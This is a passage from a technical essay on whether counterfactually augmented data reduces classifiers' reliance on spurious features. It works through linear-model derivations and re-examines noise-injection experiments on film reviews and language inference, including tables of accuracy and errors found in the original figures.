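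Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, measure the balance as the ratio of the causal features' variance to that of the spurious features. In their simulations, the spurious features agreed with the label in 90% of examples, and training weighted the other 10% more heavily to compensate. This worked for small models. Models large enough to fit every training example still relied on the spurious features when the ratio was high, and their error on the worst-affected group levelled off at around 55%, against 28.5% for the best small model. The harm from size disappeared when the data contained equal numbers of both kinds of example. CAD balances the data by adding real examples in which "horror" goes with the opposite label, rather than by reweighting existing ones.

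### When the noise is in the label

*Freeze then Train* gives a formula for the balance in a model that combines both directions of causation. The causal feature produces the label, with some randomness, and the label then produces the spurious feature, with some more. The variance of the randomness in the label is η²core, and that of the randomness in the spurious feature is η²spu. When the two features are scaled to match the label, the causal feature's share of the weight is:

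η²spu/(η²core + η²spu)

The formula is the usual rule for combining two estimates of one quantity. The causal and spurious features each estimate the label, with error variances of η²core and η²spu respectively. Their average is most accurate when it weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance. With variances of 2 and 1, the shares are 1/3 and 2/3, in the same ratio as the weights of 0.2 and 0.4 above.

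The "core noise" is randomness in the label itself, not error in measuring the causal feature. A reviewer whose words are mildly favourable might give the film three stars on one day and four on another, so even a classifier that read the words perfectly could not always predict the rating. Unlike u_y in the causal setting, this noise affects the weights, because the spurious feature contains information about the label that the causal feature lacks.

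Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues draw this distinction in general terms in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). They call causal features "fully informative" if the rest of the input adds no information about the label, and "partially informative" otherwise. They argue that causal features are fully informative in most human-labelled datasets, because annotators look only at what matters. An exception would be a blurred photograph of an animal, where the annotator might use the background to guess. By analogy, a review's genre would add information about its label if annotators consulted the genre when the opinion was unclear, but not if they judged only the opinions and made random mistakes.

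Adding measurement noise to the model in *Freeze then Train* allows a comparison with label noise. If the causal feature, the label noise and the noise in the spurious feature each have a variance of 1, both features start with a weight of 0.5. Adding measurement noise with a variance of 1 to the causal feature lowers its weight to 0.2 and raises the spurious feature's weight to 0.6. Measurement noise therefore shifts weight towards the spurious feature in this model, as label noise does. In the causal setting, only measurement noise has this effect, so evidence about noisy labels supports the noise account only indirectly.

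*NeuronTune* (2025) extends the model to data in which the spurious link holds for a share p of the examples and reverses for the rest. Its formula for the spurious weight contains the factor 2p − 1, which is zero when p is one half. Balanced data would then remove the reliance on the spurious feature at any noise level.

### Tests with flipped labels

The main theorems in *Freeze then Train* concern last-layer retraining, a popular way to fix trained networks that rely on spurious features. The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. Researchers can keep the earlier layers fixed and refit only the weights in this sum on a small dataset without the spurious link. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) explains that the method depends on the network having learned both causal and spurious features, and relying too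 heavily on the spurious ones only in the last layer.

Noise can make the repair fail by changing what the earlier layers learn. Suppose η²core is four times η²spu, so the causal share is 0.2, and the network has merged the two features into one in those proportions. The last layer must multiply the merged feature by five to restore the causal feature to a weight of one. This gives the spurious feature, now pure noise, a weight of four.

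A proof for a two-layer linear network with unlimited data shows that the error after retraining eventually falls below twice the lowest possible error if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. If the core noise is larger, the error stays above the minimum by a margin that can grow in proportion to η²core/η²spu.

They tested this on images by flipping labels. Each image in the Dominoes dataset has a photograph of a car or truck in the top half (the causal feature) and a handwritten 0 or 1 in the bottom half (the spurious feature). The researchers flipped between 0% and 20% of the photograph labels and, separately, between 0% and 20% of the digit labels. They then joined photographs and digits whose labels agreed, whether or not those labels were correct. After training a network on these images, they retrained its last layer on images with randomly paired digits and measured its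 accuracy on images with correct labels. They compared this with the accuracy of the same network before this training, when it had learned only from a large general collection of photographs, also with its last layer retrained.

Training raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when the causal noise was lower than the spurious noise. As the causal noise rose or the spurious noise fell, the benefit shrank and became a loss of as much as 12 points. At a fixed level of causal noise, noisier digits improved the result. Wrong labels could harm training even without a spurious feature, but that would not explain this improvement. The Dominoes experiment is therefore good evidence that relative noise affects which features a network learns.

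The experiment is less direct evidence about CAD. It involves no counterfactual edits, so it tests only whether noise leads to reliance on spurious features, not whether edits end that reliance or raise accuracy on text from a new source. Flipping a label also leaves the photograph sharp, so a network could still classify every test photograph correctly, whereas measurement noise would continue to limit its accuracy after training. Finally, accuracy after retraining reflects how usable the causal features are, not how much weight the original classifier gave them.

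The other two tests used photographs in which the researchers could vary only the causal noise. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the spurious feature is a background of land or water, which doesn't match the label in 5% of the training images. The researchers measured accuracy separately for each background and reported the lower figure. Training raised this figure by 1.81 points when no labels were flipped and lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% were. It was already lowering accuracy when 6% were flipped, just above the 5% spurious noise.

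The damage in Waterbirds came from training the features on noisy labels, rather than from retraining the last layer on them. When a variant kept the network's original features and retrained only the last layer, also on noisy labels, its accuracy stayed between 92.6% and 93.2% at every noise level. The ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. Because the spurious noise never varied, the test cannot show how much of the damage depended on the background.

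In CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, the corresponding benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but never became a loss, even though the causal noise reached 10% and the spurious noise was only about 6%. Training therefore doesn't become harmful simply when the two noise levels are equal. This does not contradict the theorems, because they apply to linear networks and the margin in the second theorem depends on what the network has learned.

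Nonlinear networks can also rely on a spurious feature for reasons other than noise. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network trained on data where the causal feature is whether two binary inputs differ and the spurious feature has a simple linear link to the label. During training, the spurious feature competes with the causal one and eventually suppresses it. A text classifier might learn "horror" before it learns how negation reverses an opinion, and it would then rely on genre partly because of the order of learning and partly because of the noise.

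## Working out what an edit changes and when accuracy should rise

Counterfactual edits break the correlation that leads a regression to rely on genre words. Kaushik and colleagues give two accounts of how this happens, one for each direction of causation.

### Two descriptions of an edit

In the causal setting, the edit is an intervention on the opinion words, x₁, and removes the arrow to them from the kind of production, z. Nothing then connects the genre words, x₂, to the label, so a regression relies on x₁ alone, however noisy x₁ is. CAD contains two values of x₁ for every review, one to suit each label, whereas an experimenter would normally set x₁ at random.

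In the anticausal setting, the edit is an intervention on the label, and the editor simulates the review that would have resulted. This is harder for the editor, because a reviewer who had disliked the film might have written a shorter review or discussed different scenes. But the instructions forbid unnecessary changes, so minimal edits fit the causal description better.

Editors reverse the sentiment of each review, so neither description is exact. If a kind of production usually earns praise, its revised reviews are usually harsh. In the revised reviews, x₁ therefore still depends on z, but with the opposite sign. The dependence disappears only when the original and revised reviews are pooled.

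### The weights after pooling

In the running example, suppose an editor turns each review (x₁, x₂, y) into (−x₁, x₂, −y). The product of x₁ and x₂ has opposite signs in the two versions, so their covariance falls from 1 to 0. The covariance of x₂ with the label also falls from 1 to 0. The product of x₁ and the label is the same in both versions, so that covariance stays at 2, and the variances do not change. With measurement noise of variance s in x₁, the conditions for the least-squares weights become:

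(2 + s)w₁ = 2

2w₂ = 0

At s = 1, the causal weight is 0.67 and the spurious weight is 0, compared with 0.6 and 0.2 before the edits. The causal weight is still below 1 because the edits don't reduce the noise. A regression without x₂ would have the same causal weight.

The spurious weight depends on the proportion of originals to revisions. Revisions alone would give a causal weight of 0.6 and a spurious weight of −0.2, which reverses the spurious link instead of removing it. If only a quarter of the pool were revisions, the spurious weight would be 0.09, a little under half its original value.

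Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, reach a similar condition by counting words. They consider only the edited texts and assume that editors choose which words to change independently of whether the label flips, though they warn that human edits cannot realistically meet this assumption. Under it, a word tied to one label loses that tie if the label flips half of the time. The only other way to remove the tie is to add or remove the word in every text, which is impractical. In a set of edited yes/no questions, the median flip rate across words was 43%, and almost no words had a detectable link to the answer. In a set of edited IMDb reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the links looked as strong as in the originals. Pooling originals with revisions achieves the required half, as in the "horror" tally.

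Joshi and He (2021) show in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that the calculation also works in the anticausal setting for a label of +1 or −1. They choose the edit that makes the flipped label most likely. This edit moves the causal features from one label's average to the other's and keeps each text's individual variation. In the two-feature model with variances of 2 and 1, these edits raise the causal feature's weight from 0.2 to 0.33 and lower the spurious feature's weight from 0.4 to 0.

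Unlike CAD, most data augmentation changes the spurious features and keeps the label. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes these changes as interventions on "style". Pairing each (x₁, x₂, y) with (x₁, −x₂, y) would produce the same covariances as CAD and therefore the same weights. But the designer would have to know the spurious features in advance, whereas a CAD editor only needs to know what decides the label.

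### Edits that go only halfway

Some editors might turn a scathing review into a mildly favourable one. Suppose each edit changes x₁ to −0.5x₁ and changes the label to match. The variance of the true x₁ in the pool then falls from 2 to 1.25, and its covariance with x₂ falls from 1 to 0.25. At s = 1, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are about 0.549 and 0.056.

Halfway edits therefore remove almost three quarters of the spurious weight, but they also lower the causal weight below its original 0.6. The revised opinions are closer to neutral, so noise makes up a larger share of the model's input. Edits that miss some causal features entirely cause a different problem, which depends on how many they miss.

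### Error on a new source

A lower spurious weight helps only if the link between the spurious feature and the label differs between the training and test data. Let c′ be the strength of the link from z to x₂ in the test data, so that x₂ = c′z + u₂. In the training data this strength is 1. At c′ = 0 genre is unrelated to opinion, and at c′ = −1 the link is the reverse of the one in training.

The label's own variation, u_y, adds 1 to every model's average squared error, so the figures below leave it out. At s = 1, the error of the original-only baseline is:

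0.72 + 0.04c′² − 0.16c′

The model trained on CAD ignores x₂, so its error is 0.667 for every c′.

| Spurious link at test (c′) | Original-only | Halfway edits | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0 (vanished) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

CAD is worse in-domain and better once c′ falls below about 0.37. The spurious link must therefore lose almost two thirds of its strength before the edits help. (They would also help if the link became more than 3.6 times as strong, because x₂ would then vary far more than it did in training.)

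Noise has little effect on this break-even point, which stays between 0.27 and 0.42 at every noise level. It has a large effect on how much the edits help or harm:

| Noise variance s | Change in error at c′ = 1 | At c′ = 0 | At c′ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.008 | −0.007 | −0.033 |
| 1 | +0.067 | −0.053 | −0.253 |
| 3 | +0.200 | −0.133 | −0.689 |

The change in the link therefore determines whether edits help, and the noise determines by how much.

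The figures so far are squared errors, while the experiments report accuracy. In the anticausal model with variances of 2 and 1, the baseline's accuracy is 89% in-domain, 66% if the spurious link vanishes and 34% if it reverses. The model trained on CAD scores 76% in all three cases. As with squared error, the edits begin to help when the link falls to about 0.37 of its training strength.

A changed link can do much more harm than in the running example. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates a label with two hidden causes, one of which the regression can detect only through the spurious feature. Reversing the spurious link multiplied the squared error by about 18, however large the training set. A second predictor's error rose by only 6%, but that predictor could observe the hidden cause directly, which edits would not make possible.

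People can also change the link on purpose. In another of Fokoué's simulations, a reward model, which scores a language model's responses, receives a noisy measure of content quality and gives response length a weight of about 0.53. Length doesn't affect what people prefer in this simulation, so padding a response raises its score without improving it.

### How much the link changes in practice

A genre word may be absent from the new source. Restaurant reviews rarely mention horror, so x₂ would be zero in nearly all of them. The baseline's error would then be 0.68, only 0.013 above that of CAD. This difference comes from the size of the causal weight, which does not matter to a classifier that uses only the sign of the prediction. The noise account can therefore explain a gain on Yelp only if some spurious words also occur in restaurant reviews. Some candidates are "will", "my", "has" and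 "especially", which Kaushik and colleagues report had large weights in classifiers trained on the original film reviews.

Statisticians have studied this trade-off in more general models. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) notes that a causal model withstands arbitrarily strong changes to everything except the label's own mechanism, but often predicts worse than other models when the changes are limited. As a compromise, *Anchor regression* (2018) proposes a family of regressions that minimise the worst error over all shifts up to a chosen strength. In the running example, if c′ never fell below 0.5, the baseline's worst error between 0.5 and the training strength would be 0.65, and the unedited data would be the safer choice.

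Large changes in spurious links may be uncommon in standard tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading out-of-domain benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* In most of them, models that did better in-domain also did better out of domain, which suggests that the spurious links had not changed enough to do harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that an average can also hide harm to part of a test set. For example, a small average gain on Amazon reviews could combine a loss on products for which the genre link holds with a larger gain on the rest.

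Labelled examples from the new source can show which model is better there, but a smaller gap in error takes more examples to detect. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear regression, the number needed is inversely proportional to the gap. At s = 1, detecting the gain from a vanished link would take about five times as many examples as detecting the gain from a reversed one. The paper also shows that larger shifts produce larger gaps, so knowing the causal features helps most when the new source is very different.

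### Predictions

The calculations lead to six predictions about models trained on CAD and on the same number of unedited examples:

1. In the causal setting, edits bring no gain if the model sees the causal features without noise.
2. On sources where edits help, the gain is larger when the causal features are noisier.
3. Edits help only on sources where the spurious link is much weaker than in training, or reversed.
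4. Edits cost some accuracy in-domain.
5. Adding noise to the causal features of the training data lowers accuracy, especially where the spurious link has weakened or reversed. Adding noise to the spurious features lowers in-domain accuracy but raises accuracy on those sources.
6. Complete edits do not lower accuracy on a source where the spurious link has vanished or reversed.

The first prediction assumes plenty of training data. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that a regression with more features than examples can rely on a spurious feature even without noise. In their simplest case, the only training example has a label of 2, and one causal feature and the spurious feature both equal 1. A weight of 2 on the causal feature alone fits the example exactly, and so does a weight of 1 on each feature. Training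 that minimizes the sum of squared weights gives the second solution, because its sum is 2 instead of 4.

Edits would end this kind of reliance too. Suppose a model fits both a review and an edited copy that exactly reverses x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The contributions from x₁ and x₂ must add up to y in the original and −y in the copy. Only the contribution from x₁ changes sign, so the contribution from x₂ must be zero. A classifier trained on a few thousand reviews with many thousands of distinct words could therefore gain from CAD without any measurement noise. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes reliance on spurious features even in easy tasks where the causal feature fully predicts the label.

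In the fourth prediction, in-domain accuracy falls because spurious features help when causal ones are noisy, and edits remove that help. Noise can thus make in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy move in opposite directions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find this pattern when data are noisy and contain irrelevant features.

The in-domain loss provides a rough check on a reported gain. The baseline's weights are optimal when the link is unchanged, and the CAD weights are optimal when it vanishes, so each model loses a similar amount in the other's best case (0.067 and 0.053 at s = 1). If the noise account fully explained the gain and the spurious links had merely vanished, the gain on a new source should be about as large as the in-domain loss.

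The reported gains are larger than this. For the SVM and BERT, the gains on Yelp and Amazon were about 1.4 to 3.4 times the loss on IMDb. Either some of the spurious links reversed, or the edits also helped in ways the noise account does not cover. The comparison is approximate because the test sets differ in difficulty.

The naive Bayes result contradicts the fourth prediction, since CAD raised in-domain accuracy by 3.7 points. This is probably because naive Bayes weighs each word by its own association with the label and ignores correlations between words. In the running example with no noise, such a rule would give x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0.5. The edits would remove the weight on x₂ and reduce the error from 0.5 to zero, even in-domain. Gains for naive Bayes are therefore poor evidence for the noise account.

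The calculation for the fifth prediction starts from s = 1 and adds noise with a variance of 1 to one feature, in the training data only. Noise in x₁ raises the baseline's error from 0.60 to 0.67 in-domain and from 0.92 to 1.33 when the link reverses. Noise in x₂ raises the in-domain error only to 0.61 and lowers the error when the link reverses to 0.80.

The sixth prediction is the easiest to refute. When x₂ carries no information, no other weights can do better than those learned from CAD, and any positive weight on x₂ does more harm once the link reverses. If CAD lowers accuracy on such a source, something else is wrong. For example, Joshi and He prove that incomplete edits can do worse than no edits where the spurious link has vanished.

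### What changes when the label causes the features

The first prediction fails in the anticausal setting, where CAD reduces error even without measurement noise. In that version of the running example, CAD changes the weights from 0.625 and 0.125 to 0.67 and 0, which lowers the error under a reversed link from 0.81 to 0.67, a gain of 0.15. The second prediction still holds, since the gain rises to 0.31 at s = 1 and 0.51 at s = 3.

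The third, fourth and sixth predictions also hold. Without noise, the edits raise in-domain error from 0.625 to 0.67, and they begin to help when c′ falls below about 0.42.

The fifth prediction becomes slightly broader, because noise in the spurious feature now reduces its weight even when the causal feature has no measurement noise. So if adding noise to the genre words raises accuracy on a new source, that is evidence that the model relied on those words, but it does not show that measurement noise caused the reliance.

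## Running the noise-injection test and reading its results

Researchers can test the fifth prediction by adding noise to training data. Kaushik and colleagues did this by replacing words with random ones. They treated rationales as causal features and non-rationales as spurious ones. Replacing rationales should then lower accuracy, especially on new sources, while replacing non-rationales should raise accuracy on those sources.

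### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Mark the rationales in every training text. In the 1,707 original IMDb reviews, these are the words that the editors changed.
2. Replace a share of the rationales, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, with words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and leave the labels alone. Do the same separately for the non-rationales.
3. Train a classifier on the altered text, and repeat the replacement and training five times.
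4. Measure the average accuracy on unaltered text from IMDb and from new sources.

Random words are unrelated to the label, like the measurement noise in the linear models, and substituting them keeps each review at its original length. Repeating the process guards against relying on a single draw, which might spare or replace the most useful words by chance. The test text is unaltered, so any change in accuracy reflects what the classifier learned, not the difficulty of reading damaged reviews. Guessing scores 50% on the new sources, so a score well below that means the classifier is using cues that predict the wrong label there.

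Replacing a feature differs slightly from adding noise to it, because the true value is lost, but the effect on the weights is similar. In the running example with no other noise, swapping x₁ for an unrelated value of the same variance in half of the examples keeps the variance of x₁ at 2 but halves its covariances with x₂ and the label to 0.5 and 1. The least-squares conditions become 2w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 and 0.5w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so both features get a weight of 0.4.

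The number of replaced words also has to be comparable, since more random words could do more damage wherever they fall. Film reviews contain many more non-rationales than rationales, so the same percentage replaces more non-rationales. Kaushik and colleagues therefore marked on their graphs the percentage of non-rationales that matches the total number of rationales in a review of median length. The imbalance makes the predicted result harder to get, because replacing all the rationales has to do more harm than replacing all the non-rationales while adding fewer random words.

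### Results for film reviews

The table shows accuracy in percent for classifiers trained on the 1,707 original IMDb reviews. The last column gives the highest accuracy across the ten levels of non-rationale replacement.

| Classifier | Test source | No replacement | All rationales replaced | All non-rationales replaced | Best level for non-rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 89.0 |
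| SVM | Revised IMDb | 51.8 | 17.1 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| SVM | Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 | 84.1 |
| SVM | Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 | 77.4 |
| SVM | Twitter | 62.5 | 50.1 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| BiLSTM | IMDb | 81.5 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 77.5 |
| BiLSTM | Revised IMDb | 49.4 | 29.7 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| BiLSTM | Yelp | 71.2 | 46.4 | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| BiLSTM | Amazon | 65.4 | 44.2 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| BiLSTM | Twitter | 59.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
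| BERT | IMDb | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 88.2 |
| BERT | Revised IMDb | 82.2 | 31.8 | 81.0 | 93.1 |
| BERT | Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 | 85.4 |
| BERT | Amazon | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 | 79.2 |
| BERT | Twitter | 76.4 | 52.6 | 58.7 | 76.3 |

Replacing the rationales had the predicted effect. Accuracy fell on all three new sources for every classifier, and in eight of these nine cases it fell further than on IMDb. The exception is the BiLSTM on Twitter, where accuracy started at 59.3% and had little room to fall.

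The scores on revised reviews show that the classifiers had come to rely almost entirely on words that the editors left alone. A classifier that ignored the edited words would give both versions of a review the same label and be right about exactly one of them, so its accuracies on original and revised reviews would add up to 100. With all rationales replaced, the sums are 93.8 for the SVM, 93.5 for the BiLSTM and 100.8 for BERT, down from 139.6, 130.9 and 169.6.

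Adding noise to the non-rationales had mixed results. The SVM improved on every new source, and its score on Yelp peaked at 84.1% when half of the non-rationales were random. The BiLSTM improved on Yelp and Amazon but lost 1.3 points on Twitter. BERT reached 85.4% on Yelp with a tenth of the non-rationales replaced, then declined to 70.1% as more were replaced. On Twitter, BERT never rose above its starting score.

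The large gains on revised reviews, such as the SVM's rise from 51.8% to 74.3%, are weaker evidence than the gains on new sources. Editors produced the revised test reviews the same way they produced the rationales, by changing the words that decide the label and keeping the rest. Any classifier that gives less weight to the kept words should do better on them.

BERT's decline at high noise levels does not occur in the linear models, where noise in x₂ can only bring the weights closer to those learned from CAD. One likely reason for the decline is that BERT was trained on fluent text and represents each word in context, while the SVM uses only word counts. When all the non-rationales are random, the opinion words are no longer part of sentences. Khani and Liang mention a similar problem in earlier work, where removing spurious features from a learned representation also damaged the causal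 ones. High noise levels are therefore a poor test of the prediction for BERT.

### Comparing the gains with those from edits

In the running example at s = 1, replacing x₂ completely gives weights of 0.67 and 0, the same as training on CAD. If the noise account is right, replacing non-rationales should therefore produce the same gain as the edits. The next table compares the two gains in percentage points. The CAD gains are measured against training on an equal number of unedited reviews.

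| Classifier | Test source | Gain from CAD | All non-rationales replaced | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Yelp | 3.7 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| SVM | Amazon | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| SVM | Twitter | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| BiLSTM | Yelp | 1.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| BiLSTM | Amazon | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| BiLSTM | Twitter | 7.5 | −1.3 | 0.5 |
| BERT | Yelp | 2.3 | −13.6 | 1.7 |
| BERT | Amazon | 3.3 | −14.4 | 3.0 |
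| BERT | Twitter | 10.2 | −17.7 | −0.1 |

For the SVM, the gains are close on all three sources. The last column somewhat overstates the gains because it shows the best of ten levels, chosen after the results were known, but the SVM gained even with every non-rationale word replaced. This fits the idea that edits help the SVM mainly by ending its reliance on unedited words.

The two networks' large gains on Twitter do not fit the pattern, probably because their baselines were unusually low. The BiLSTM scored 59.3% on Twitter after training on 1,707 originals but only 50.7% after training on twice as many. CAD brought it to 58.2%, still below the score from the smaller set. BERT's Twitter baseline has the same problem.

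### Longer reviews and errors in the figures

Kaushik and colleagues repeated the test on an older collection of film reviews by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified each label. These reviews contain up to 2,678 words and punctuation marks, compared with at most 330 in the edited set, so the researchers replaced BERT with Longformer, a similar network built for long texts.

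Replacing all the rationales lowered Longformer's accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 62.2%. Kaushik and colleagues write that replacing all the non-rationales raised it by 3.9 points, but their appendix shows a fall of 3.9 points, from 88.6% to 84.7%. The other Longformer figures in their sentence match the appendix, so the sentence probably has the sign wrong. Accuracy did rise at moderate noise levels, peaking at 89.9% when 50% or 60% of the non-rationales were random. Because it fell when all of them were, Longformer's results, like BERT's, only partly support the prediction.

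The same passage gives 17.3 points as the SVM's in-domain loss from replaced non-rationales, but that is Longformer's loss. The appendix shows the SVM falling from 87.5% to 50.0%. On Yelp, the SVM lost 14.6 points with all non-rationales replaced and 16.9 with all rationales replaced. These two losses are much closer together than those for the shorter reviews.

The largest gain on a new source in either collection came from the BiLSTM trained on the longer reviews, which went from 50.5% to 70.0% on Yelp with all non-rationales replaced. This gain is also the least trustworthy. Before any replacement, the model scored exactly 50.0% on Twitter, which suggests that it gave every tweet the same label. The gain on Yelp may only mean that a classifier which had failed on short texts began to work.

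In the experiment on the shorter reviews, the SVM's starting score on IMDb is 87.8%, but the same paper elsewhere reports 80.0% for an SVM trained on the same 1,707 reviews. All the SVM's scores on original and revised IMDb reviews in this experiment match a whole number of reviews out of 245, the size of the validation set. For example, 87.8% is 215 out of 245, and no whole number out of the 488 test reviews gives that figure. The scores therefore probably come from a single run on the validation reviews, which the researchers had also used to tune the SVM. Chance alone could move such a score by two or three points. The SVM's in-domain losses of about 10 points are too large to be chance, but the difference between 76.7% and 78.0% could easily be.

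### Results for language inference

The researchers also ran the test on natural language inference, training BERT on part of SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which annotators had marked the deciding words. Many pairs have only one or two such words, too few to replace in steps of 10%, so they kept only pairs with at least ten marked words. No neutral pair had that many, so BERT classified pairs only as entailment (one sentence follows from the other) or contradiction.

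This selection produced the opposite imbalance to the one in the film reviews. Many of the chosen pairs have more rationales than non-rationales, so replacing all the rationales adds more random words than replacing all the non-rationales. Kaushik and colleagues therefore repeated the test on pairs in which the two counts were within 30% of each other. In the table, "matched" and "mismatched" are two test sets from MNLI, which covers many genres. Only the matched set's genres also occur in MNLI's training data, but both sets come from new sources for a model trained on SNLI.

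| Test source | All selected pairs: none / rationales / non-rationales replaced | Similar word numbers: none / rationales / non-rationales replaced |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6 / 71.9 / 85.4 | 90.0 / 69.7 / 74.9 |
| Revised first sentences | 72.7 / 51.4 / 70.4 | 66.9 / 51.5 / 62.5 |
| Revised second sentences | 84.7 / 53.2 / 79.2 | 79.2 / 61.8 / 70.8 |
| MNLI matched | 75.6 / 53.3 / 70.8 | 74.1 / 54.6 / 61.9 |
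| MNLI mismatched | 77.9 / 52.5 / 72.8 | 76.1 / 54.4 / 61.1 |

Replacing non-rationales lowered accuracy on MNLI at every noise level, so the prediction held only in the sense that replacing rationales lowered accuracy more. This difference depends partly on the number of random words. In the first run on MNLI matched, replacing all the rationales lowered accuracy by 17.5 points more than replacing all the non-rationales. The gap was only 7.3 points when both conditions had similar numbers of random words.

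In the second run, replacing 10% of the non-rationales lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI matched from 74.1% to 67.6%, more than half of the total loss from noise in non-rationales. Replacing 10% of the rationales lowered it to 66.4%, so at low noise levels it made little difference whether the noise replaced rationales or non-rationales.

The spurious links in SNLI may also hold in MNLI, so the absence of a gain does not refute the noise account. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes a linear Gaussian model in which the label has two causes but only one is observed. A third variable, which does not affect the label, carries information about the hidden cause. Including this variable in the regression lowers the error on new data as long as it remains a reliable sign of that cause. If some non-rationales in SNLI work this way, replacing them would lower accuracy on MNLI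 too.

Non-rationales may also be necessary for the task. "Superb" is favourable in almost any review, but whether "outdoors" contradicts another sentence depends on what that sentence says. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (2021), training with marked rationales improved out-of-domain accuracy for sentiment but not for language inference. Annotators had marked a smaller share of the vocabulary in the sentiment data, which suggests those rationales were more distinctive.

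The same paper reports that marked words were more common in entailment pairs than in contradictions, which could distort the noise test. If this also holds for the pairs that Kaushik and colleagues selected, replacing a share of the rationales puts more random words into entailment pairs. BERT could then learn to treat random words as a sign of entailment. Unaltered test pairs contain no random words, so this cue would push BERT's answers towards contradiction and its accuracy towards 50%. Some of the harm from replacing rationales would therefore come from the cue that the random words create. Putting the same number of random words into each class would remove this cue.

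### Words picked by attention and saliency

To see whether the pattern depends on human judgment, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the film-review test with words that software picked. One method used the attention weights of a BiLSTM, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a review. The other used saliency, which measures how strongly a small change in a word's representation would change the output. The table shows accuracy on Yelp, which was 79.9% for the SVM and 83.7% for BERT before noise was added.

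| Who or what picked the words | SVM, picked words replaced | SVM, other words replaced | BERT, picked words replaced | BERT, other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human editors | 51.5 | 81.4 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Attention | 75.9 | 74.4 | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| Saliency | 72.2 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 53.1 |

Only the human edits show the full pattern. The words picked by attention mattered no more to the SVM than the rest of the review. BERT's accuracy on Amazon rose from 76.2% to 79.3% when all the picked words were replaced, so most of the words it relied on must have been elsewhere. Its 68.9% on Yelp with all of them replaced may be an error or a failed run, since it scored 85.4% with 90% of them replaced. Saliency did somewhat better with the SVM, which lost 7.7 points on Yelp without the picked words and 1.3 without the others.

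Both methods look for words that influence a classifier, whether those words are causal, like "wretched", or spurious, like "horror". *Feature salience* (2026) argues that such explanations depend on how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. Kaushik and colleagues suggest using the noise test to check whether an attribution method has found the causal words, and both methods failed that check.

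These runs also serve as a control for the small gains from replacing non-rationales, and they show that BERT's gain is not specific to non-rationales. Replacing a tenth of the human non-rationales raised BERT's accuracy on Yelp by 1.7 points, but replacing a tenth of the words picked by saliency raised it by 4.6 points, and replacing a tenth of the words not picked by saliency raised it by 4.3. On revised reviews, BERT's accuracy rose from 82.2% to between 91.2% and 93.4% when a tenth of any group of words except the human rationales was replaced with random words. Either a little noise helps BERT in general or its starting scores were too low.

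The SVM's gain is more convincing. Its best score on Yelp was 84.1% with human non-rationales replaced, and no higher than 81.7% with either of the software's selections. The SVM therefore provides the clearest sign that a classifier relied on unedited words, but it has no learned representation that could be noisy.

The results for the longer reviews are less useful here. The SVM's scores are identical whether attention or saliency was used to pick the words to replace, on all five test sets and at every noise level. At least one of these sets of scores must be a copying error.

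### Why the test does not identify the cause

The test gives good evidence that edited words behave like causal features in film reviews. Classifiers deprived of these words did badly on new sources and relied more on the remaining words. Depriving classifiers of words picked by software did not have the same effect. The SVM results indicate that an ordinary classifier relies on unedited words and performs worse as a result.

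Another part of the noise account is that noise in the causal features made classifiers rely on unedited words in the first place. Kaushik and colleagues added their noise to classifiers that already relied on these words, and the effect would have been similar whatever had caused that reliance. In the anticausal version of the running example, the spurious feature gets some weight even without measurement noise, yet added noise shifts that weight in the same directions as in the causal setting.

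A network can also rely on a spurious feature because it is easier to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes networks that favoured a more accessible feature over one that predicted the label better. Replacing non-rationales would also reduce this reliance.

### A direct test

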